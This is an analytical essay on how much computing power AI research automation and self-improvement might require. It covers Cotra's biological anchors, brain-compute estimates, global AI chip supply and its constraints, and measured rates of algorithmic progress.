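A single H100 at full speed would take 32 years to do this much computation, the same as the person. Ten thousand of them would take 28 hours, or about three days at a more realistic 40 percent of full speed. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, Google had used about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train its PaLM model by May 2022. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) repeats Epoch AI estimates, collected by a chatbot, of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4 and more than 10^26 for GPT-4.5. The GPT-4.5 estimate is equivalent to over a hundred human lifetimes of computation.

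Cotra did not think 10^24 would be enough with the methods of 2020, and multiplied it by about 1,000. One reason was that networks learn from far more experience than people do. GPT-3 trained on about as much text as a person could read in 100 lifetimes, and AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, had 10,000 lifetimes of practice. Babies may also be born with useful expectations about faces, objects and language, which a network has to learn. Cotra also argued that if so little compute were enough, some rich company would probably have trained a transformative model already. Cotra therefore gave less weight to amounts that companies had already tried or could easily afford, and this raised the median for this anchor to about 10^28.

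The estimate at the other extreme counts the computation in all animal nervous systems since the first neurons evolved, roughly 10^16 seconds ago. Cotra assumed that the typical ancestor was about as complex as a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system might perform 10^4 FLOP/s, and that 10^21 such animals were alive at any time. Together they performed 10^25 FLOP/s, so the total is 10^41 FLOP.

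The remaining anchors use a formula for the cost of training:

training compute = *F* × *H* × *D*.

*F* is the FLOP the model performs per "subjective second", the time it needs to take in as much as a person does in one second. *H* is the *horizon*, the number of subjective seconds it takes to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. *D* is the number of stretches of that length the model needs to learn from. For a model somewhat larger than a brain, Cotra set *F* at about 10^16. *D* grows with the number of weights, which she put at about 3 × 10^14 for a network of the usual kind.

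The horizon, *H*, was Cotra's largest source of uncertainty. A customer-service program may get feedback on a call within minutes, but someone planning a research project may wait years for the result. Raising *H* from one second to 32 years multiplies the training compute by a billion.

The *genome anchor* keeps the long horizon but replaces the number of weights with the 7.5 × 10^8 bytes of information in human DNA. Cotra doubted it and tested it with a hypothetical model the size of a small part of a mouse brain (*F* = 10^11) that learns to pick up new video games within an hour (*H* = 3,600). With one hour of practice per byte of DNA, training would take about 3 × 10^23 FLOP and cost about $2 million at 2020 prices. Researchers had tried various ways to build such a fast learner without success, which suggested that the anchor was too low.

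The table gives the median for each anchor, as Epoch AI summarises them, and compares it with a training run of 10^26 FLOP.

| Anchor | Training compute (FLOP) | Compared with 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime, unadjusted | 10^24 | 100 times less |
| Human lifetime, adjusted | 10^28 | 100 times more |
| Network, horizon of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^32 | 10^6 times more |
| Genome | 10^33 | 10^7 times more |
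| Network, horizon of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 3 × 10^8 times more |
| Network, horizon of 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 10^11 times more |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10^15 times more |

Cotra gave the three network anchors a combined weight of 65 percent, the genome and evolution anchors 10 percent each, and the lifetime anchor 5 percent. She gave the remaining 10 percent to the possibility that even 10^41 FLOP would not be enough.

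The figures in the table differ by a factor of up to 10^17. Even if today's largest training runs were a million times too small, that shortfall would be tiny compared with the disagreement between the methods. The hardware has been sufficient since 2022 if the unadjusted lifetime figure is right, but it is still far from sufficient if the evolution figure is right. Epoch AI adds that forecasts of this type are hard to test because they usually predict only when AI will reach the human level, not the stages before it.

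### Discovering the algorithm

Running and training an AI both require already knowing what to run and how to train it. Finding that out takes additional computing power. Yampolskiy quotes Alan Turing's 1950 suggestion to build a program like a child's mind and educate it. Turing hoped that a child's brain had "rather little mechanism" and would be easy to program. The lifetime anchor covers only the computation needed for the education, since evolution had already designed the child's brain. The evolution anchor includes the computation needed for the design, but it assumes that the design process is as wasteful as natural selection.

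Engineers can be much more efficient than evolution. Cotra points out that training AlphaStar took about 10^23 FLOP, less than animal nervous systems performed in a single second. If engineers were no more efficient than evolution, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the earliest jellyfish-like animals. Natural selection also used far more animals than an efficient search would need, and whether an animal had offspring depended partly on luck. However, the 10^41 FLOP figure covers only the nervous systems. Repeating evolution on a computer would also require simulating a world for the animals to live in.

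FLOP counts exclude much of the work of discovery, because people do the thinking. Once someone finds a better way to train networks, everyone who knows the method can use it without repeating the search.

The separate compute requirements help explain why AI could not do research unaided when training runs passed 10^24 FLOP. The brain may do more computation than Carlsmith's central estimate. At 10^17 FLOP/s, a lifetime comes to 10^26 FLOP, which the largest runs have reached, but at 10^21 FLOP/s it comes to 10^30 FLOP, which is probably still out of reach. With present training methods, networks may also learn much less from each FLOP than a brain does. The lifetime figure also leaves out whatever evolution built into the brain, and nobody knows how much compute a network needs to make up for that.

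If the central estimate is right, the brain uses an algorithm that could turn the computing power of 2022 into a capable researcher. In that case, researchers lacked the algorithm rather than the hardware, which counts against the popular claim that computing power is the main obstacle. The estimate does not show that present methods could do the same with present hardware, or that researchers will find the better algorithm soon.

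### Yudkowsky's objection and the replies

Yudkowsky (2021) rejected the whole approach of forecasting AI from the brain's computing power. His *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* stages an imaginary conversation with Moravec, who in 1988 had projected human-level AI for about 2010. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with the full range of human abilities.) Yudkowsky makes two main objections. A brain and an AI program may use computation in such different ways that knowing how much one uses tells us almost nothing about how much the other needs. Researchers also keep finding new methods, so the amount of compute needed is likely to change before anyone can afford the amount in the forecast.

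The blogger Scott Alexander reviewed the dispute in *Biological Anchors* (2022). He reports that Yudkowsky expected AI to arrive sooner than Cotra did, even though earlier forecasts like Moravec's had been too early. Yudkowsky said Moravec had made his mistake by ignoring training. Alexander reports that Yudkowsky, if pressed for an anchor, would put the computing power needed for training somewhere between that of a childhood and that of all of evolution. This covers almost all of Cotra's range.

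Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, defended the anchors as a way of "bounding, not pinpointing" the date. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Karnofsky argued that some of the more extreme amounts of compute will probably become available this century. If training a huge network with known methods would work at that scale, a cleverer method could only bring the date forward. This answers Yudkowsky's point about new methods, but the bound holds only if enough training of this kind would succeed. Cotra put the chance of that at about 90 percent with an amount of compute in the range of the evolution anchor.

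*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* criticizes that anchor because it depends mostly on nematodes, whose nervous activity had little to do with how humans came to think. It also argues that if someone multiplies five numbers that are each wrong by a factor of two, the errors partly cancel, and the answer is typically wrong by a factor of less than five. But if one number measures the wrong thing, its error can be any size, and averaging the result with other estimates will not remove it.

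Cotra's forecast gave even odds of transformative AI by about 2052, which now looks late. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander (2026) found that her largest mistake was underestimating the growth of *effective compute*, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Later calculations showed that it had grown about 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold, mostly because algorithms had improved faster than she assumed. Putting the higher rate into an updated version of her model moved the date to about 2030. Alexander also noted that using only the most plausible anchor would barely have changed Cotra's forecast.

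A roughly correct date would be only weak evidence that the anchors were correct, because with growth that fast, an error of a factor of 1,000 in the compute required moves the date by only about three years. As long as it continues, such fast growth also makes a large shortfall in compute weaker evidence of a distant date.

The network anchors allow a rough check. Claude Mythos Preview's 50 percent time horizon of at least 16 hours is well inside Cotra's range of 17 minutes to 12 days, for which the median was 3 × 10^34 FLOP. Even a model trained with 100 times the 10^26 FLOP of GPT-4.5 would have used only 10^28, about 3 million times less than that median. Better algorithms since 2020 explain part of the gap, but a threefold improvement every year for six years gives a factor of only about 700.

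The comparison is imperfect, because the length of a task is not the same as the horizon in the formula, and a transformative model would have to do more than finish half of such tasks. Cotra had also suggested that less computing power might be needed if skills learned over short horizons, such as predicting the next word, carried over to longer work. These skills seem to have carried over to a considerable extent.

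### Limits on self-improvement itself

Computing power would matter less if self-improvement were impossible for some deeper reason. Yampolskiy collected many arguments for such limits, beginning with physics. Every computer, including a quantum computer, needs matter and energy, and physical laws limit how much calculation a given amount of either can support. Yampolskiy thinks today's machines are obviously far from any limit set by the matter available in the universe.

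Some of the arguments are about problems that even a superb intelligence could not solve any better. For instance, programs already play checkers perfectly. For many other problems, the number of steps in every known exact method grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Yampolskiy says better answers to these will have to come from more hardware, not more intelligence.

This seems to favour the popular claim, but faster hardware helps little when the work grows exponentially. If each extra item in a problem doubles the work, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more items in the same time. AI research also rarely needs exact solutions. For example, training a network means finding weights that are good enough rather than the best possible.

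The computer scientist Matt Mahoney makes another argument, about a program that produces a series of improved versions of itself. Anyone who has the first version can reproduce the thousandth by running it and counting to a thousand. A complete description of the thousandth version therefore needs only the first program and the number 1,000, and the length of a number grows very slowly, with its logarithm. In this technical sense, the later versions contain hardly any more information than the first. The argument applies only to a program cut off from the world, because an AI that runs experiments or reads new data takes in information that its original code did not contain.

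Yampolskiy also describes a program that speeds up other programs and is then applied to itself. It might become 20 percent faster the first time and 3 percent faster the second, then stop improving after a few more rounds. Judging a successor is also difficult, because nobody has a good test for intelligence above the human level, and a change that improves one ability may damage another. These problems are reasons to expect diminishing returns or mistakes even on faster machines.

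Yampolskiy excludes buying more hardware from recursive self-improvement. Extra memory or processors make a system faster but no better at improving itself, so to qualify, it would have to design a better kind of memory rather than buy more of the same kind. He concludes that upper limits exist but that we are "probably very far from reaching them". None of the arguments implies that the limit is at the level of today's computers.

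### Research without a whole mind

The brain-based estimates are all for a machine that can do everything a person can, or nearly everything. An AI that improves AI does not need to walk or recognise a friend's voice. Yampolskiy guesses that self-improvement requires roughly human intelligence, but adds that a less intelligent system might be able to start the process.

A single skill can need far less computing power than a whole mind. Deep Blue played chess about as well as the best human with a thirtieth of the speed that Moravec thought a whole mind would need. In 2020, Cotra expected that models trained over short horizons, which need the least computing power of the three network anchors, could do parts of an AI researcher's job, namely routine coding, finding errors in programs and looking up relevant papers.

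Research judgement, which the agents in the shadow evaluations lacked, may be harder to separate from the rest of human intelligence. Alexander says the forecasters on the AI Futures team guessed that serious recursive self-improvement would require AI to handle tasks lasting from a few weeks to a few months. If they are right, AI would need to sustain much longer projects than it can now, but would not need to carry out the years-long plans at the far end of Cotra's range.

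Running an AI researcher could also take much less computing power than a brain uses. A network that uses 100 billion weights for each word fragment performs about 2 × 10^11 FLOP per fragment. At 50 fragments a second, faster than anyone can read, that is 10^13 FLOP/s, the bottom of Carlsmith's main range. Nobody knows whether a network of that size could become a good researcher. The 900,000 researcher-equivalents in Davidson and Houlden's definition would need about 900,000 H100s running at full speed if each researcher-equivalent took 10^15 FLOP/s, but only about 9,000 if each took 10^13.

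## How much computing power is there, and how long can it keep growing?

By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold AI chips with the combined speed of about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). New chips take weeks or months to install, so perhaps 16 million H100-equivalents were running. At 10^15 FLOP/s each, their total speed was 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP/s. That would match 16 million human brains on Carlsmith's central estimate, or 160,000 if a brain needs 10^17 FLOP/s, the top of his main range.

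These figures are based on peak speeds, and real programs run well below the peak. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database converts other chips into H100s by comparing their peak speeds in 8-bit arithmetic. Its sales figures are estimates, because most chip companies don't publish exact numbers.

If all 16 million H100-equivalents worked on one training run for a year at 40 percent of full speed, they would perform about 2 × 10^29 FLOP. That is 20 times Cotra's adjusted lifetime anchor but one five-hundredth of the median for the lowest network anchor. The largest run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a four-hundredth as much. Companies may since have trained larger models without publishing the figures.

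### How fast the stock is growing

Epoch AI first estimated that the world's AI computing power had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling every seven months. It now estimates that the computing power added each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Some signs point to a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between generations of chips.

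The first figure is for the total stock and the second for additions to it. The stock tripled in 2025, when companies added about 13 million H100-equivalents to the 7 million they already had. If additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock will reach about 53 million at the end of 2026 and 137 million a year later. The stock's yearly growth will then have slowed from 3-fold to about 2.6-fold, even though additions kept growing at the same rate.

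The compute used in training runs has grown faster than the total stock of computing power. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the compute used to train the most notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010, or more than a billionfold in 15 years. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

Part of that growth came from longer training runs. Epoch AI found that runs have lengthened about 1.4-fold a year since 2020 and will probably stop lengthening around 2027, when they reach nine months. Instead of training for longer than that, a developer would do better to start later with newer chips and methods. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, annual growth in training compute would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips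 at once.

### Better chips and more chips

The computing power added each year can grow because chips improve or because companies spend more on them. Epoch AI divided the combined performance of all the chips sold in each quarter by their combined price, and found that performance per dollar rose about 49 percent a year from 2023 to 2025. The companies with the largest cloud data centres, known as hyperscalers, have been raising their capital spending by about 70 percent a year. Multiplying 1.49 by 1.7 gives about 2.5, which is the factor by which the computing power added each year has grown annually since 2024. Measured in doublings, better chips account for a little under half of that growth and extra spending for the rest.

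Spending mattered more than performance per dollar in the boom that followed ChatGPT. Quarterly sales of the chips in Epoch AI's price data rose 16-fold, from about $4 billion at the start of 2023 to $60 billion at the end of 2025, while performance per dollar rose only 2.5-fold.

Performance per dollar also rises in jumps. It hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Since the early 2010s, it has doubled about every 2.5 years, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Chips have also become faster by using less precise numbers, because halving the number of bits roughly doubles the speed. Common formats have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, so this method can add little more speed. The 49 percent figure does not include these gains, because Epoch AI's measure of performance adjusts for the number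 of bits.

Energy efficiency has improved at a similar rate. Nvidia's B200, released in 2024, does about three times as much computation per watt as its A100 of 2020. Because cost and efficiency have improved together, a dollar's worth of new chips draws about as much electricity as a dollar's worth of old ones. Demand for power therefore grows roughly in line with total spending on chips.

These trends have made calculation fairly cheap. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, puts the rent of an H100 in early 2026 at around $2 an hour. At 40 percent of full speed, the 10^24 FLOP of Cotra's unadjusted lifetime anchor would take about 700,000 chip-hours and cost $1.4 million. This would use about a million kilowatt-hours of electricity, since an H100 draws 700 watts and the rest of the data centre roughly doubles that.

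However, better chips do not always make compute cheaper to rent. Todd reports that the price of compute used to fall about 30 percent a year but rose about 30 percent in four months of 2026. Epoch AI links the rise to tight supply and suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic, both expanding fast, were largely responsible.

### What laboratories use their compute for

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that five developers were using about 6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, less than half of all those running. OpenAI had about 1.7 million, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and xAI 0.6 million. Google DeepMind's figure could be anywhere from 1 to 2.5 million, because Google does not say how it divides its chips among the laboratory, cloud customers and its other businesses.

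Customers use much of this compute. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and inference for its products. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion that year on compute for research and training, and $2.7 billion on inference, according to figures collected by Epoch AI.

Final training runs account for only a small part of the research budget. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which about $500 million went to the final runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, artificial training data, basic research and models it never released.

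Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, checked whether OpenAI was unusual. Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, had just published their research spending because they were selling shares to the public. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of each company's final runs as follows:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour.

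*Utilisation* is the share of a chip's peak speed that a program actually uses, and 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour.

| Company | Research compute | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |

One might expect a company that follows the leaders to need fewer experiments, because it can learn from them what works. MiniMax fits this pattern, but Z.ai does not. MiniMax's high share depends on a single video model, and would be about 12 percent without that model's family.

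These shares measure spending, not FLOP. Experiments use chips less efficiently than a final run does, because researchers debug programs, restart failed jobs and leave machines idle between trials, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the compute than of the cost. Even so, developing a model takes several times as much compute as training it, which supports Vinge's view that discovering the right program would take more hardware than running it.

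### How many AI workers could a cluster run?

An AI that replaced human researchers would also need inference compute, and current clusters could supply a lot of it. Consider a cluster of a million chips that each peak at 10^15 FLOP/s, somewhat smaller than OpenAI's total at the end of 2025. When a model writes text, the chips spend much of their time fetching weights from memory instead of doing arithmetic, so assume a utilisation of only 5 percent. The cluster then supplies

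10^6 × 10^15 × 0.05 = 5 × 10^19 FLOP/s.

Each running copy, or agent, of the model at the end of the last section needs 10^13 FLOP/s to write 50 word fragments a second. The supply is therefore enough to run 5 million agents, or five per chip. If they worked around the clock, they would work as many hours as 21 million people with 40-hour weeks.

The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. Each row of the table changes one of them.

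| Change to the example | Number of agents |
|---|---|
| Each agent writes 10 fragments a second | 25 million |
| Utilisation is 20 percent | 20 million |
| None | 5 million |
| Half of the chips run experiments instead | 2.5 million |
| The model uses ten times as many weights per fragment | 500,000 |
| Each agent needs 10^15 FLOP/s, Carlsmith's central estimate | 50,000 |
| Each agent needs 10^17 FLOP/s, the top of his main range | 500 |

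Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 5 to 20 percent for reinforcement learning, in which a model spends much of its training time writing text, so the first example is at the cautious end. Todd's estimates are similar. He thinks an H100 can run about ten workers at the level of GPT-5, and that the world's compute could do the work of about 100 million people with that model's abilities. Five agents on each of 20 million chips would also make 100 million.

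A count based on FLOP leaves out memory. Agents that run on the same chips can share one copy of the weights, but each also needs memory for the text it is working on, which limits how many can share a chip. Newer hardware has eased the problem. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes an index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. By this index, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

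At $2 per chip-hour and five agents per chip, an agent costs 40 cents an hour. One that needed 10^15 FLOP/s would use 20 chips and cost $40 an hour, slightly less than the $50 that Todd gives as a typical hourly wage for American white-collar workers. One that needed 10^17 FLOP/s would cost $4,000 an hour. Running costs alone would rule out an autonomous AI researcher only if it needed far more computing power than Carlsmith thought likely, or were much slower than a person. But rents might not stay at $2. Todd argues that if AI could do a remote employee's work, companies would bid up the price of compute towards the value of that work.

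If each chip runs five agents, several companies already had enough chips in 2025 to run Davidson and Houlden's 900,000 researcher-equivalents, but they did not have a model that could do the work.

### What could slow or stop the growth

**Electricity.** By late 2025, AI data centres had a power capacity of tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York State's peak demand. The International Energy Agency (IEA) expects the electricity use of all data centres to double to 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030 under current policies, with AI responsible for about three quarters of the increase (Asianet Newsable, *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, November 2026). The agency says delays in grid connections and shortages of power equipment are holding back growth. In Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland, planned projects far exceed what the grids can now support,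 and some will never go ahead.

The AI share of that increase works out to about 43 gigawatts of constant demand. If AI data centres draw about 30 gigawatts now, their power use would rise roughly 2.5-fold. Chips that became 30 percent more efficient each year would multiply the computing power per watt by 3.7 over five years. Together, these changes would make the world's AI computing power roughly nine times as large by 2030. Growth of 2.5-fold a year would instead make it almost a hundred times as large. If the IEA is right, growth will have to slow well before 2030 but won't stop.

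That slowdown is hard to see in the largest projects so far. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Epoch AI also reports that the record for computing power has doubled every seven months since August 2024. A developer without a grid connection can wait for one, build elsewhere or generate its own electricity. These options take time and money, but none requires a new kind of computer.

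**Packaging and memory.** An AI chip combines a processor and several stacks of very fast memory in a single package. Epoch AI found that the four largest designers of AI chips took more than 90 percent of the world's supply of both this memory and advanced packaging in 2025, but only about 12 percent of advanced processor production. Factories that make processors for phones could therefore switch to AI, but there is hardly any packaging or fast memory left to divert from other uses, so making more AI chips will require new production lines for both.

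Building these takes years. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, says chip production is limiting the growth of AI computing in 2026. One company, TSMC, makes nearly all advanced AI chips, mostly in Taiwan, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print their finest features. A war or an earthquake in Taiwan could abruptly interrupt growth.

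Normally, the shortage slows growth but does not stop it. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of computing power in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the second. That was more than OpenAI's total computing power in use nine months earlier. In the longer term, chip designers also face physical limits on how small transistors can be.

**Local opposition and government policy.** On 3 November 2026, American voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres. They opposed the data centres on nearly every measure, Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. Opponents complain about utility bills, water use and air pollution. Votes like these can block a project or raise its cost, but a developer can usually try another town.

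National policy can also limit the growth of computing power. US export controls restricted the Chinese company Huawei's access to TSMC, so it relies on a separate manufacturing chain. Huawei's large AI data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the computing power of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has also smuggled in chips, which may provide a third of its total computing power. A ban agreed by all the countries that make or buy advanced chips could stop growth, but that political decision would not show that the existing hardware was too weak.

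Capital spending on AI will approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1 percent of world output. Epoch AI expected the five largest hyperscalers' capital spending to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. To keep raising their spending, these companies have to borrow or bring in other investors. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026, according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (November 2026). The Bank of England warned that such borrowing was adding to financial risks.

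In an August 2026 case study of Anthropic, Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle for the leading laboratories. Anthropic's annualized revenue had risen from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of that year, enough to buy many chips. If investors lost confidence, new construction could fall sharply, but the installed chips would remain. Leading AI chips have typically been used to train the largest models until about four years after their release.

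The present growth cannot last long without a much larger economy. OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in both 2024 and 2025 while the world's total roughly tripled, so its share grew. In an example from Epoch AI, two leading laboratories start with 20 percent of the world's computing power and quadruple their own each year while the total triples. They double their share in two and a half years and hold about 80 percent within five. After that, they can't grow much faster than the total.

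Companies would have to more than double their capital spending every year to quadruple total computing power annually, even with steadily better chips. If spending doubled each year from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030, nearly 8 percent of the world's present output. Epoch AI thinks that would be feasible only if AI began to speed up economic growth dramatically.

Money is therefore a more lasting limit on growth than a shortage of packaging. New factories can end a shortage, but no industry can double its share of the economy every year for long. The fourfold growth would end, but slower growth would continue. Even with flat spending, companies would keep adding chips for years, and each year's chips would be better than the last.

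### What a slowdown would do to AI progress

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how much slower growth in compute would delay more capable AI. They used METR's time horizon as the measure of ability, and their model has three parts:

1. The time horizon depends on training compute and on the quality of the algorithms.
2. Investment in compute also improves algorithms.
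3. From 2019 to 2025, both compute and the time horizon grew at constant exponential rates.

From these, they derive that the growth rate of the time horizon must be proportional to the growth rate of compute. They describe some experimental evidence for this but call it limited. When they apply the model to OpenAI's own projection of its compute, AI reaches one-month tasks at 80 percent reliability seven years later than it would if the past trend continued.

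A simpler calculation shows why the delay can be so long. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) starts from a 50 percent time horizon of 39 minutes, for OpenAI's o1 model, and a doubling time of 218 days. At that rate, the horizon reaches about one working month after eight doublings, or 4.8 years. If compute grew 2.2-fold a year instead of fivefold, it would double half as often. Under the proportional rule, the time horizon would also double half as often, so the eight doublings would take 9.6 years.

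The time horizon has recently grown faster than in that example. A doubling every 218 days would have taken it from o1's 39 minutes in December 2024 to about three hours in April 2026, but METR measured at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. This does not necessarily contradict the proportional rule. Todd thinks the two most likely explanations for that model's lead are an unusually large increase in training compute and chance. He notes that the model costs about five times as much to use as earlier ones, which suggests it is about five times as large.

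The slowdown had not reached the leading laboratories by late 2026 either. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, and its spending was growing about fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI. But OpenAI's plans imply slower growth. It expects its data centre capacity to be in the low double digits of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, capacity would grow 2.5-fold a year, down from threefold in both 2024 and 2025.

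The seven-year delay is weaker evidence about self-improving AI than it may seem. Whitfill and colleagues state that their model rules out a "software-only singularity", a runaway acceleration driven by better software without more hardware. Its forecast therefore cannot help settle whether one could happen, which is one of the main questions about self-improvement. If AI could do much of the work of improving algorithms, slower growth in compute might matter less.

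METR's paper takes a middle position. METR expects limits on compute to slow the growth of time horizons somewhat, but also expects developers to compensate in part by investing more in algorithms. It adds that AI will probably automate a substantial part of AI research once time horizons reach tens of hours, close to the level METR has measured for Mythos Preview. This would shorten the time remaining until AI can complete one-month tasks. Cunningham and colleagues point out, however, that progress in algorithms has so far depended on growth in compute.

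## How far can better algorithms stand in for more hardware?

In some fields, better software has improved results as much as better hardware. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider showed this in 2020 with SAT solvers, programs that look for a combination of true and false values that satisfies a long logical formula. They ran solvers from 2019 on computers from 1999, and solvers from the early 2000s on computers from 2019. The two combinations solved about the same number of problems. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues cite this test as background in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which examines how much of the progress in language models came from better methods and how much from more compute.

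If better algorithms can replace compute, a developer short of chips can wait for better software instead of a new kind of computer. But if better algorithms help only when compute also grows, they cannot make up for compute that has stopped growing.

### Measuring progress in algorithms

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so it measures gains from hardware and software on one scale. Suppose a laboratory trains a model with 10^26 FLOP, using methods three times as efficient as last year's. Its effective compute is 3 × 10^26 FLOP in last year's terms, because last year's methods would have needed that much compute to get the same result.

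The simplest way to measure algorithmic efficiency is to fix a level of ability and track how much compute is needed to reach it over time. Hernandez and Brown did this for image recognition in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). They took the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the current wave of interest in neural networks, and trained later networks until they matched it. By 2019, the most efficient one needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet had. Algorithmic efficiency therefore doubled every 16 months, while Moore's law, the long-run trend of improvement in chips, would have made computing only 11 times cheaper over the same seven years.

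Such results depend on details of the comparison. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training images. If its makers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold.

The other method is to fit an equation to many models at once. Ho and colleagues started from a *scaling law*, which predicts a language model's *loss*, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word fragment:

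loss = *E* + *a*/*N*^α + *b*/*D*^β.

*N* is the number of weights, *D* is the number of word fragments in the training text, and *E* is the error that no model could avoid. The other letters are constants that the researchers estimate from data. Training takes about 6 × *N* × *D* FLOP.

Ho and colleagues then let the effective values of *N* and *D* grow exponentially with the year of publication. If a 2020 model beats the equation's prediction for a 2015 model of the same size trained on the same amount of text, they attribute the difference to better methods. They fitted the equation to about 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a gain of nearly threefold a year, or 22,000-fold over the period. Growth in compute still contributed more to the overall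 improvement. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) used a similar method for image recognition and found that compute and better methods contributed about equally.

The equation assumes that everyone who publishes at the same time has equally good methods. That is clearly false, and the error could make the estimate much too high or too low.

### Current estimates

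Anson Ho, who co-led the 2024 study, reviewed the newer evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026). His best guess is that the compute needed for a given ability now falls about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. His estimate includes everything that makes training more efficient, such as better data and *post-training* (the later stages in which developers teach a model to follow instructions or reason at length).

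Other recent estimates of algorithmic progress are also above threefold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many tests of ability into one score, and its main method gives about sixfold a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives 60-fold.

The estimates differ so much partly because developers rarely publish their training compute, which leaves few models to compare. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. If algorithms became five times more efficient every month, they would improve by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million, in a year. Ho dismisses figures like that as outliers.

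The highest estimates also describe catching up, which is easier than advancing the state of the art. MIRI's figure tracks the least compute any developer has used to match a level of performance that some model had already reached. A developer who is catching up can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the abilities of Google's BERT model and took 3 percent of the training compute. But that 3 percent leaves out the compute used to train BERT, which DistilBERT depended on. The first AI researcher better than any existing model would have no stronger model to learn from, so distillation is little guide to how much compute it would need.

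The choice of rate matters a great deal. Suppose a result takes 10^27 FLOP today, which would cost about $1.4 billion at the early 2026 rent of $2 per H100-hour. The table shows what happens if only the methods improve.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute needed after three years | Cost at the same rent | Years until 10^24 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 3 × 10^26 FLOP | $415 million | 17 |
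| 3-fold | 4 × 10^25 FLOP | $52 million | 6 |
| 10-fold | 10^24 FLOP | $1.4 million | 3 |

If better software made training ten times more efficient each year, then after three years a small firm could afford a training run that only the richest companies can afford today, but if the yearly gain were 1.5-fold, the run would still be affordable only to large companies.

### A public record of progress

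Most improvements at AI companies are secret, but the NanoGPT speedrun is open to anyone. Contestants train a small language model to a fixed loss on eight H100 GPUs as fast as they can, and each record builds on the last. METR (2026) examined the 77 records that 36 contributors set between May 2024 and March 2026. Together, these records cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

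METR sorted the records by where each idea came from. Techniques imported from papers or software libraries account for a 6.7-fold speedup, adaptations of existing work for 3-fold, and ideas invented in the contest for 1.6-fold. Simple changes often had large effects; one contestant gained 30 percent by switching to a newly released library. The most important invention was Muon, a rule for adjusting the weights during training, which developers have since used in much larger models such as Kimi K2.

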